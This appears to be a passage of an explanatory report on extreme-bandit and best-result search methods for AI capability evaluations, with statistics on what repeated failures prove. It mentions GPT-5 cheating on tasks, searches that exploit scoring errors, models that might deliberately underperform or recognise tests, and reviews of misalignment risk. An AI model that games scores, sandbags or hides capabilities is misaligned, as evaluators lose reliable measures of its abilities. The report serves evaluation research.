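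Waiting times do have a Pareto tail, but the tail contains the worst outcomes, so ExtremeHunter, which looks for the heaviest tail, would choose the configuration with the longest waits. Across a benchmark, the configuration with the larger b, and so the lighter tail, eventually solves more tasks, whatever its success rate on the first attempt. Angell and colleagues saw a similar reversal. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did at first, but to more after about 1,000 answers per request.

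Zuo and Zhu's bound for dividing attempts among tasks holds for any positive success rates, so long waits don't invalidate it. Long waits also make the method more valuable, since equal division takes roughly fifty times as many attempts for 100 tasks with b = 0.5. But the total number of attempts is nearly impossible to predict, because most of it depends on one or two tasks that would only show up as failures in a pilot study.

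When the goal is to find the largest success probability among many prompts, a Gumbel tail would support a guarantee like Max-CB's. Here an arm is a source of prompts, and a pull draws one prompt and measures its success probability. If the straight line in Jones and colleagues' method continues up to success probabilities near 1, the chance that a prompt's success probability is within d of 1 is proportional to d^κ for small d, which is the form of assumption Max-CB needs. MaxUCB's theorem requires the chance to be proportional to d itself, so it would apply only if κ were 1. In the example with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, κ is about 5.7, so prompts that nearly always work would be extremely rare. Each pull could also take hundreds or thousands of runs, because it has to measure a prompt's success probability.

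## What happened when best-result search was tried with language models?

As of December 2026, no published dangerous capability evaluation appears to use an extreme bandit. The nearest experiments come mostly from program search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, an automatic test scores each version, and only the best version counts. These systems mostly use ordinary bandit rules and adjust what counts as a reward. The clearest use of a true extreme bandit is in a search for mathematical formulas that doesn't involve a language model.

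### Rewarding large improvements

A program search can use several language models, and the most useful one may change as the search goes on. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, treat each model as an arm and each request for a new program as a pull. Their system chooses with UCB1, a version of the standard UCB rule, which picks the arm with the highest average reward plus a margin for uncertainty. If a new program scores s, the reward is

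$$\exp\big(\max(s - s_0,\,0)\big) - 1,$$

where s₀ is the score of the parent program (the one the model was asked to improve) or of the search's initial program, whichever is higher.

The exponential gives higher rewards to models that occasionally make large improvements. Suppose one model always improves the score by 0.1, and another improves it by 1 in one attempt in ten. Their average improvements are equal, but their average rewards are 0.105 and 0.172. The effect depends on the scale of the scores. If all the improvements were ten times smaller, the average rewards would be almost equal, at 0.01005 and 0.01052.

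ShinkaEvolve therefore borrows from the extreme bandit problem but does not solve it. UCB1 still averages the rewards, and those rewards measure improvement over the parent program rather than over the best program so far. A model that raises a program's score from 0.3 to 0.6 earns a large reward even if another program has already scored 0.9.

The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 programs to beat the packing found by Google's AlphaEvolve, an earlier program search system. The bandit's contribution is less clear, because Lange and colleagues describe it as slightly better than choosing models at random in one place and significantly better in another. Rejecting programs nearly identical to earlier ones made a big difference.

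Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026), in *MadEvolve*, used the same idea for three problems in cosmology but dropped the exponential. They found the raw improvement more stable as a reward because scores in these problems change fairly smoothly. They also multiply the exploration margin by a factor below 1 after every request, so it shrinks towards zero. A model that does badly in its first few attempts may then never be tried again, which would be a serious flaw in a search for rare successes. MadEvolve improved on its starting algorithm in all four of its main runs, but those results don't separate the bandit's contribution from that of the rest of the system.

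In an early version of one of Li and colleagues' problems, the score was the average accuracy across all scales. The search found programs that scored highly by giving up accuracy at large scales, where it mattered most, for small gains elsewhere. These programs were scientifically useless, so they added a penalty for poor large-scale accuracy. Any search for the highest score also favors results that exploit mistakes in the scoring, so an evaluator has to check the best run by hand before treating it as evidence of a capability.

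### Training a model towards its best attempt

Instead of choosing among fixed models, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on the single problem they want to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, makes 25,600 attempts in 50 rounds and updates the model after each round, at a cost of about $500 per problem. The usual training objective would be the average score, but they only need one excellent solution. They therefore use an entropic objective. For a score R and a positive number β, it is

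$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big].$$

Dividing by β makes the result comparable with a score. When β is close to zero, e^{βR} is approximately 1 + βR, so J_β/β approaches the average score. When β is large, the highest scores dominate the expectation. If the highest possible score M occurs with probability p, then

$$\frac{J_\beta}{\beta} \approx M - \frac{\log(1/p)}{\beta},$$

which approaches M as β grows. The second term is a penalty for rarity, and a larger β makes it smaller.

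The two configurations from the first section show the change from one limit to the other. Configuration A scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while configuration B scores 0.9 in one run out of twenty and 0.2 in the rest.

| β | J_β/β for A | J_β/β for B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.550 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 0.552 | 0.392 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.602 |
| 100 | 0.577 | 0.870 |
| Limit for large β | 0.600 | 0.900 |

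B overtakes A at a β of about 8.5, much as it overtakes A at 17 runs when only the best run counts. A larger β therefore acts like a larger budget of runs. As β goes to infinity, that budget becomes unlimited, and a configuration that scored 0.91 once in a billion runs would rank above B. At β = 100, however, the rarity penalty would lower that configuration's value to about 0.70.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no single value of β that worked well throughout training. A large β made early training unstable, and a small one gave almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. They therefore set β separately for each group of 64 attempts, so that the weights were about as uneven as if they had discarded half the attempts and weighted the rest equally. If one attempt did better than the other 63, which all had the same score, it would get about 31% of the total weight, compared with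 1.6% under equal weighting.

TTT-Discover also has to choose which earlier solution each new group of attempts should start from. It gives each solution an index,

$$\text{best result from starting there} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,P_s\,\frac{\sqrt{1+t}}{1+N_s}.$$

Here P_s is larger for solutions with higher scores, N_s is the number of times the search has started from solution s or its descendants, and t is the total number of starts. Similar rules in game-playing programs use the average result instead of the best one. Like MaxUCB, this rule adds an exploration bonus to a maximum, so it is close to an extreme bandit. But new arms appear throughout the search, the model that produces them keeps changing, and the method has no regret guarantee.

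Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the method by removing or replacing parts on one task, which was to write fast code for a graphics chip. Lower times are better.

| Version | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Constant β | 1,484 |
| Training on the average score | 1,986 |
| No training | 2,061 |
| Simpler choice of starting points | 1,329 |
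| Always starting from scratch | 5,274 |
| 25,600 independent attempts, no training | 5,352 |

The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Training towards the maximum gave a 39% shorter time than training towards the average, but building on earlier solutions had a larger effect. Without building on them, even the full training objective did only slightly better than independent attempts. The comparison doesn't test whether ranking starting points by their best result works better than ranking them by their average.

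Independent attempts were more competitive on Erdős' minimum overlap problem, where the goal is to lower an upper bound. They reached 0.380906, which was better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 but worse than TTT-Discover's 0.380876.

An evaluator could use this kind of training only if the threat model includes people who can fine-tune the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also limit the method to continuous scores, and they consider sparse and pass-or-fail scores the most important direction for further work. If all 64 attempts at a pass-or-fail task fail, the attempts get equal weights and the model has nothing to learn from.

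### A true extreme bandit in a search for formulas

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression*, use an extreme bandit with a proved regret bound. Symbolic regression is the search for a short formula that fits a set of data. Their program builds formulas one symbol at a time, and each possible next symbol is an arm. A pull completes the formula and scores its fit between 0 and 1. The program chooses the arm with the highest value of

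$$\text{best score so far} + 2\left(\frac{\ln t}{N_k}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where t is the number of pulls so far and N_k the number of pulls of arm k. In their main experiments, γ is 1/2, which makes the bonus shrink much more slowly than MaxUCB's. At step 100, an arm with 20 pulls has a bonus of 0.96, compared with 0.01 under MaxUCB's recommended setting.

The theorem assumes that an arm with maximum M exceeds a score x with probability (1 − x/M)^a. A larger a makes scores near the maximum rarer. The chance of coming within 10% of the maximum is one in a hundred for a = 2 and one in 100,000 for a = 5. If γ is at most 1/a for the best arm, then for large n,

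$$\text{oracle's shortfall from } M = O\!\left(n^{-1/a}\right), \qquad \text{extreme regret} = O\!\left(\frac{\ln n}{n^{1+1/a}}\right).$$

The regret shrinks faster than the gap between the single-arm oracle's expected best result and the maximum. After 10,000 pulls, that gap is still about 15% of the maximum if a = 5, but only 4% if a = 3. Once the bandit has found the best arm, making good results less rare can therefore help more than dividing the pulls more cleverly.

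Huang and colleagues did this by letting the program alter and combine the best formulas it had found. On a standard set of problems, the value of a was mostly between 4 and 6 before this change and between 2 and 4 after it, except on one problem where it fell below 2. With the bandit rule alone, the search was very sensitive to the size of the exploration bonus and often failed on complicated formulas. The combined method, with a budget of two million formulas per run, recovered the correct formula in 93.3% of runs on that set, compared with 92.3% for the best rival.

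Few evaluators could do as many runs as this theorem requires. For twenty configurations, nineteen of them with maxima 0.3 below the best one's, the regret bound applies only from about 7,600 runs. The theorem also assumes that each arm's scores come from a fixed distribution, but in a tree search the distribution changes as the program makes better choices further down the tree.

### Dividing calls among parallel searches

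Two program searches with identical settings can end very differently, because each tends to keep refining whatever approach it finds first. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bandit allocator called BaSE to reduce this dependence on luck. It starts ten separate searches, treats each as an arm, and decides which one gets the next call to the language model.

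BaSE is not an extreme bandit either, because it uses three ordinary bandit rules: UCB; Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average reward for each arm and picks the arm with the highest; and EXP3.P, which picks arms at random with probabilities that depend on their past rewards. The rewards are the programs' scores, though the final result is the single best program. Xing and colleagues present this combination as a heuristic and have no regret bound for it.

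BaSE was tested on three geometry problems with three small open models, in eight combinations of model and problem. Each method had 512 calls, and a score of 1 roughly matches the best published solution. The baselines included a single greedy search, which always works on its best program so far, and three systems that maintain several populations of programs: OpenEvolve, CodeEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. BaSE's average score was 12.3% higher than that of the strongest of these three systems.

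The reported 12.3% is based on whichever of the three bandit rules did best in each combination. Thompson sampling alone would have given 10.9%, and taking the ten searches in turn would have given 5.6%. The table lists the hardest problem separately. That problem is to place eleven points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

| Method | Triangle problem (2 models) | Other problems (6 combinations) | All eight |
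|---|---|---|---|
| Single greedy search | 0.466 | 0.934 | 0.817 |
| Best of OpenEvolve, CodeEvolve and ShinkaEvolve | 0.445 | 0.917 | 0.799 |
| Ten searches, chosen at random | 0.441 | 0.966 | 0.835 |
| Ten searches, in turn | 0.458 | 0.972 | 0.844 |
| BaSE with UCB | 0.555 | 0.975 | 0.870 |
| BaSE with EXP3.P | 0.569 | 0.959 | 0.862 |
| BaSE with Thompson sampling | 0.656 | 0.963 | 0.886 |

On the other problems, running ten searches helped, but using a bandit to choose among the searches worked no better overall than taking turns. Thompson sampling's entire advantage over taking turns comes from the triangle problem, where its results varied widely. It averaged 0.87 (standard error 0.17) against 0.72 for taking turns with one model, and 0.44 (standard error 0.21) against 0.20 with the other. Each difference is about one standard error, so these results are weak evidence that the bandit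 helped.

The result also depended on how many new programs a search wrote at each step. The average of 0.87 comes from searches that wrote two. When they wrote four, Thompson sampling averaged 0.33, below the 0.55 of a single greedy search that also wrote four.

The evidence on speed is more favourable. With the first model, Thompson sampling needed 101 generations to reach a score of 0.7 on the triangle problem in at least 90% of simulated repeats, while choosing searches at random needed 367. Running between five and twenty searches usually worked best, and running fifty left too few calls to develop any of them.

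Xing and colleagues also examined why individual searches got stuck. In one search on the circle problem, the model wrote programs that placed circles in fixed rows, and the best score had stayed at 0.82 for 110 generations. In generation 438, the model first used a standard optimisation library, and the score jumped to 0.98. A search on another problem reached 0.67 in its eighth generation and did not improve in the remaining 504. A bandit could not have predicted from the scores alone which of the two searches was about to improve.

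### When almost every reward is zero

Bandit rules did worse in an experiment on improving written instructions for a language model. In *StraTune*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, revise the instructions that another, Claude Haiku 4.5, used for a task. In each round, the system could revise the instructions directly, refine a separate draft over several rounds, or generate several versions and compare them. StraTune lets the revising model choose among these strategies after reading recent failures and a record of earlier attempts. Liu and colleagues compared this with choosing at random, taking the strategies in turn, and using three ordinary bandit rules, all with the same budget.

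| How the system chose a strategy | Documents | Mathematics | Websites | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StraTune | 92.1 | 65.9 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| At random | 91.1 | 64.0 | 46.6 | 52.5 |
| In turn | 91.7 | 65.4 | 46.1 | 52.1 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 91.9 | 55.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| UCB1 | 90.9 | 38.4 | 46.0 | 53.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 91.4 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 53.6 |

On the mathematics test, all three bandits did much worse than random choice. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewards. The system accepted at most two revisions per run, so the bandits' reward was almost always zero. The bandits either kept exploring or stuck with the first strategy that earned a reward.

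Some of the gap may be chance. When Liu and colleagues repeated StraTune's sequence of strategies on reordered training data, the mathematics score fell from 65.9 to 51.7. Two runs with the same sequence can therefore differ by 14 points, though UCB1 trailed by 27.

An extreme bandit would have had the same difficulty, since the maximum of a series of zeros is also zero. An evaluator running a pass-or-fail test on a capability the model rarely shows would face this problem for most of the budget. StraTune had more information because the revising model could read what had gone wrong. But reading the failures was not enough by itself, since StraTune scored only 34.1 on mathematics without the record of earlier attempts.

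### Cyber agents with a fixed computing budget

The closest study of dangerous capabilities is *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). It measures how much an attacker with limited computing power could improve an existing hacking agent without outside help. With a budget of eight hours on one H100, a chip used to run AI models, the agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises rose by more than 40% relative to its starting level. Wei and colleagues compared several ways of using the budget, including repeated attempts and having the model refine its own prompt after failures, but they did not use a bandit to divide the budget among these methods.

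The study separates settings where the attacker can retry from settings where a failed attempt has lasting consequences. Repeated sampling is useful only when the attacker can retry. Even then, refining the prompt achieved more than repeating the same attempt with the same computing budget. Similarly, in TTT-Discover, building on earlier solutions worked far better than making thousands of independent attempts.

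Prompt refinement breaks an assumption behind most extreme bandit algorithms, that an arm's distribution never changes. Suppose one configuration succeeds in 5% of runs however often the evaluator repeats it. Another starts at 1% but gains one percentage point after each failure, because the model revises its prompt. (The numbers are invented.)

| Runs | At least one success, fixed prompt | At least one success, refined prompt |
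|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 9 | 37% | 37% |
| 20 | 64% | 90% |

When success rates don't change between runs, the same configuration is best for a pass-or-fail task at every budget. Here, the fixed prompt is better for up to eight runs and the refined prompt is better for nine or more. Always running the configuration most likely to succeed next also fails, because the proof for that rule requires that no configuration becomes more likely to succeed after a failure. The rule would never choose the refined prompt, since its first run has only a 1% chance of success.

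An algorithm designed for improving arms would not necessarily do better. Rising Bandits would have dropped the circle search that was stuck at 0.82 as soon as another search scored higher. It would also miss progress on a pass-or-fail task, where the best score can stay at zero while every refinement makes a success more likely.

An evaluator can restore fixed distributions by treating a whole sequence of refinements as one pull and starting each sequence from the original prompt. The sequences are then independent, and the usual theorems can apply. But if each sequence takes ten runs, a budget of 200 runs allows only twenty pulls. With twenty configurations, trying each one once uses the whole budget, so a bandit algorithm has no pulls left to allocate.

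## What has been shown if the search finds no success?

One success proves that a model can do a task, as long as the score is correct. A search for the best result can also pick out a grading error or a cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review caught OpenAI's GPT-5 cheating many times. A series of failures proves less than a success, because it only puts an upper limit on how often the tested configurations succeed, and only if the runs were independent and the success rates stayed the same.

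### From a row of failures to a limit

If each run succeeds with probability p, then N independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. A high p makes a long row of failures unlikely, so an evaluator who sees one can rule out high values. By the usual standard, that means every value that would produce N failures less than 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^N < 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1-0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

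After 299 failures in a row, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. The rule of 59 is the same calculation for a limit of 5%.

The 95% means that an evaluator who always calculates limits this way will set one too low at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance depends on how likely each value of p was before the test. For a task from the earlier example, in which a share √p of tasks have a success probability below p, the chance would be about 99%.

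A limit of 1% may not be reassuring. If p is just under 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once 63% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with m attempts has at most a chance q of success, the evaluator needs

$$N \ge m\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

failures and no successes. For q = 10%, that is about 28 times the attacker's number of attempts. At $10 a run, the evaluator would spend about $28,000 to rule out an attack that costs $1,000 to try. Against an attacker with $1 million, the bill would be $28 million, for one configuration and one task.

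### Six configurations and 600 failures

Suppose an evaluator divides 600 runs among six configurations and all of them fail. If each configuration's limit has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one of the six is too low can reach 26%. The usual correction allows each limit only a sixth of the 5%:

$$p_k < 1-\left(\frac{0.05}{6}\right)^{1/N_k}.$$

| Runs of a configuration | Limit for it alone | Limit that holds for all six together |
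|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.95% |

With 100 runs each, all six success rates are below about 4.7% with 95% confidence. With 500 runs on a favourite and 20 on each of the others, the limit is about 1% for the favourite and 21% for the rest.

The correction is stricter than necessary if the evaluator decides in advance to state limits only when every run fails. The limits in the middle column then already hold for all six configurations together. If any configuration's success rate were above its limit, the chance that all its runs fail would be below 5%, and the chance that all 600 runs fail can't be higher than that. An evaluator who also wants to report limits for five configurations after the sixth has succeeded needs the limits in the right-hand column.

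The uneven division can still be the better way to find a success. If the favourite succeeds in 0.5% of runs and each of the others in 0.1%, the uneven division finds at least one success 93% of the time, compared with 63% for the equal one. But it can do worse if the favourite is the wrong choice. If the favourite succeeds in 0.1% of runs, one of the others in 5% and the rest in none, the uneven division finds no success 22% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the equal one.

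Algorithms that favor high scores can leave much larger gaps. In the earlier example with 100 runs, MaxUCB gave configuration B only four runs unless one of them scored 0.9. Four failures leave open any success rate up to 53%. Dividing the runs equally among the configurations makes the highest upper limit on their success rates as low as possible. Lowering that limit to 1% for each of twenty configurations takes 299 failures per configuration, or 5,980 in total, and costs about $60,000 for one task.

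### When results steer the search

A bandit algorithm chooses each configuration after seeing earlier results, so the evaluator doesn't fix the numbers N_k in advance. But if the task is pass-or-fail and the algorithm is deterministic, the chance that every run fails is the same as if the evaluator had chosen the same configurations in advance. Every result before the first success is a failure, so the evaluator could feed the algorithm 600 imaginary failures and write down all 600 choices before starting.

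Partial scores, such as the number of steps completed, make the list unpredictable, but the limits still hold if success has a fixed definition. For example, suppose a configuration succeeds in 3% of runs. An evaluator can set that configuration's individual limit below 3% only if its first 99 runs all fail, which happens less than 5% of the time, whatever the evaluator's reason for continuing. David and Shimkin use a related fact in the proof of their lower bound. Given the same history, an algorithm's probability of choosing a particular arm next is the same whichever hypothesis about the arms is true, so these probabilities cancel out when the proof compares two hypotheses.

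The calculation can fail when success means beating a configuration's own best score. If the evaluator fixes the number of runs, N, in advance, then 1 − 0.05^{1/N} is a 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that another run would beat the best so far. But a search might drop a configuration after five runs if its best score is low, and otherwise continue to 100. The limit can then be too low at either point. In the worst case, the search drops the configuration exactly when its five-run limit is too low, and the total error rate rises from 5% to 9.7%. More points at which to drop a configuration can raise the error rate further.

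Evaluators may also use partial scores to stop a run early when the agent seems stuck. If they count stopped runs as failures, they are measuring the success rate of shortened runs, not full ones. Suppose full runs succeed 2% of the time, and half of those successes come from runs that looked hopeless at the halfway point. An evaluator who stops hopeless-looking runs there has a 13% chance of seeing 200 failures in a row, and would then set an upper limit of 1.5% on the success rate, below the true rate. With full runs, the chance of this mistake would be under 2%.

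Repairs have a similar effect. If an evaluator studies the failures and fixes the scaffold after every ten runs, only ten of the first 100 failures belong to the latest version. The upper limit on that version's success rate is then 26% rather than 3%. The earlier failures might also be evidence about the latest version, but only if the evaluator can show that the repairs, which were meant to raise the success rate, barely changed it.

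A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case the limit applies only to its behavior in the search, not its capability. METR judged deliberate underperformance unlikely for GPT-5 after an AI review of the model's reasoning.

### Scores and configurations that nobody has seen

Max-CB stops only when it is very likely that no tested configuration can score much higher than the best result so far. This conclusion is only as reliable as the algorithm's assumption about how rare top scores can be.

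On a pass-or-fail task, one might assume that every configuration that can succeed does so in at least 5% of runs. Then 59 failures in a row are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a configuration can't succeed at all. Without the assumption, they show only that its success rate is below 5%, with the same confidence. At a rate just under 5%, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

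The failures would look the same if the true success rate were one in a million, so they can't confirm the assumption. An evaluator who relies on this kind of guarantee needs other evidence for the assumption, such as results from similar tasks.

These limits apply only to configurations that the evaluator ran. If six configurations each fail 100 times, a seventh could still succeed every time. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a prompt can change the success rate enormously.

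An evaluator can learn something about untried configurations by drawing at random from a defined set. For example, ten prompts, five scaffolds and four sets of tools make 200 combinations. If 59 random draws with one run each all fail, the average success rate across the set is below 5% with 95% confidence. But an attacker will look for the best combination. If a single combination always succeeded and the others never did, the average would be only 0.5%, and the 59 draws would miss it 74% of the time. Jones and colleagues, among others, try to estimate the best case from a sample, but such forecasts depend on an assumption about the tail of the distribution.

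### Budgets that were still too small

The compute budget is part of the configuration, so failures at one budget don't put an upper limit on the success rate at a larger one. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reported tests of how much the budget matters. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Existing results from two cyber benchmarks brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

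Each model made five attempts at every task. On the five main benchmarks, it made five with feedback on its answers and another five without, and could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. Token limits ranged from 5 million to 100 million per attempt, and on the main benchmarks they were about ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. To make such long attempts possible, the scaffold replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary.

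McFadyen and colleagues plotted performance against the number of tokens used. They treated a curve as still rising if, at the token limit, it was gaining at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Token limit per attempt | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 10 million | all 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 30 million | some |
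| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | some, mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 5 million | some |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 10 million | none of 6 |
| Hacking exercises | 71 | 50 million | all 10 |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | 100 million | 3 of 5 |

A curve that is still rising may be rising slowly. On TerminalBench, raising the token budget from about 7.3 million, the top of the usual range, to 10 million added only 1.3 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though this figure is imprecise because there were only twelve tasks. The result most relevant to dangerous capabilities comes from the hacking exercises, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a model that failed an exercise might have solved it with a larger budget.

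Some of the failed attempts were cut short. On TerminalBench, 39% of the unsuccessful attempts with feedback ended because the model had used all its tokens. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of attempts without feedback ended because another model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent. Stopping there saves money on unproductive loops, but it also means that a flat curve can result from the testing procedure. McFadyen and colleagues make the same point about plateaus in general, and don't treat them as proof that a model has reached its limit.

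Five attempts are also too few to rule out success on a single task, because five failures are consistent with any success rate up to 45%. If a model failed all five attempts at each of 70 tasks, the 350 failures would imply an average success rate below about 0.9%, but that average could still include one task that the model solves 40% of the time.

To compare generations of models, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it at least twice, which excludes lucky successes. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would meet this standard only 8% of the time with five attempts. This rule is reasonable for tracking progress, but an evaluator worried about an attacker who can retry needs to count lucky successes too.

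McFadyen and colleagues call their results a "conservative lower bound" on what more inference compute can achieve. They used one simple scaffold and left out more elaborate methods, such as having a separate program check answers and guide the search.

### Judging risk from limited capabilities

Setting an upper limit on a model's capabilities also requires tasks that the model fails. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some in research and development. The model solved several that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities with these tasks and said it would need to develop additional hard tasks.

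METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread detailed instructions in difficult tasks and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR also considered trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Unlike the limits calculated above, this judgement has no stated error rate.

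Safety assessments can depend heavily on such judgements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

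The main reason for this low-risk judgement would be weaker if the models could do more than the tests showed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two such possibilities among its limitations. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and they might recognise tests more often than it believes.

A judgement based on limited capabilities also has to be renewed as models improve. Sixteen days after the misalignment review, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
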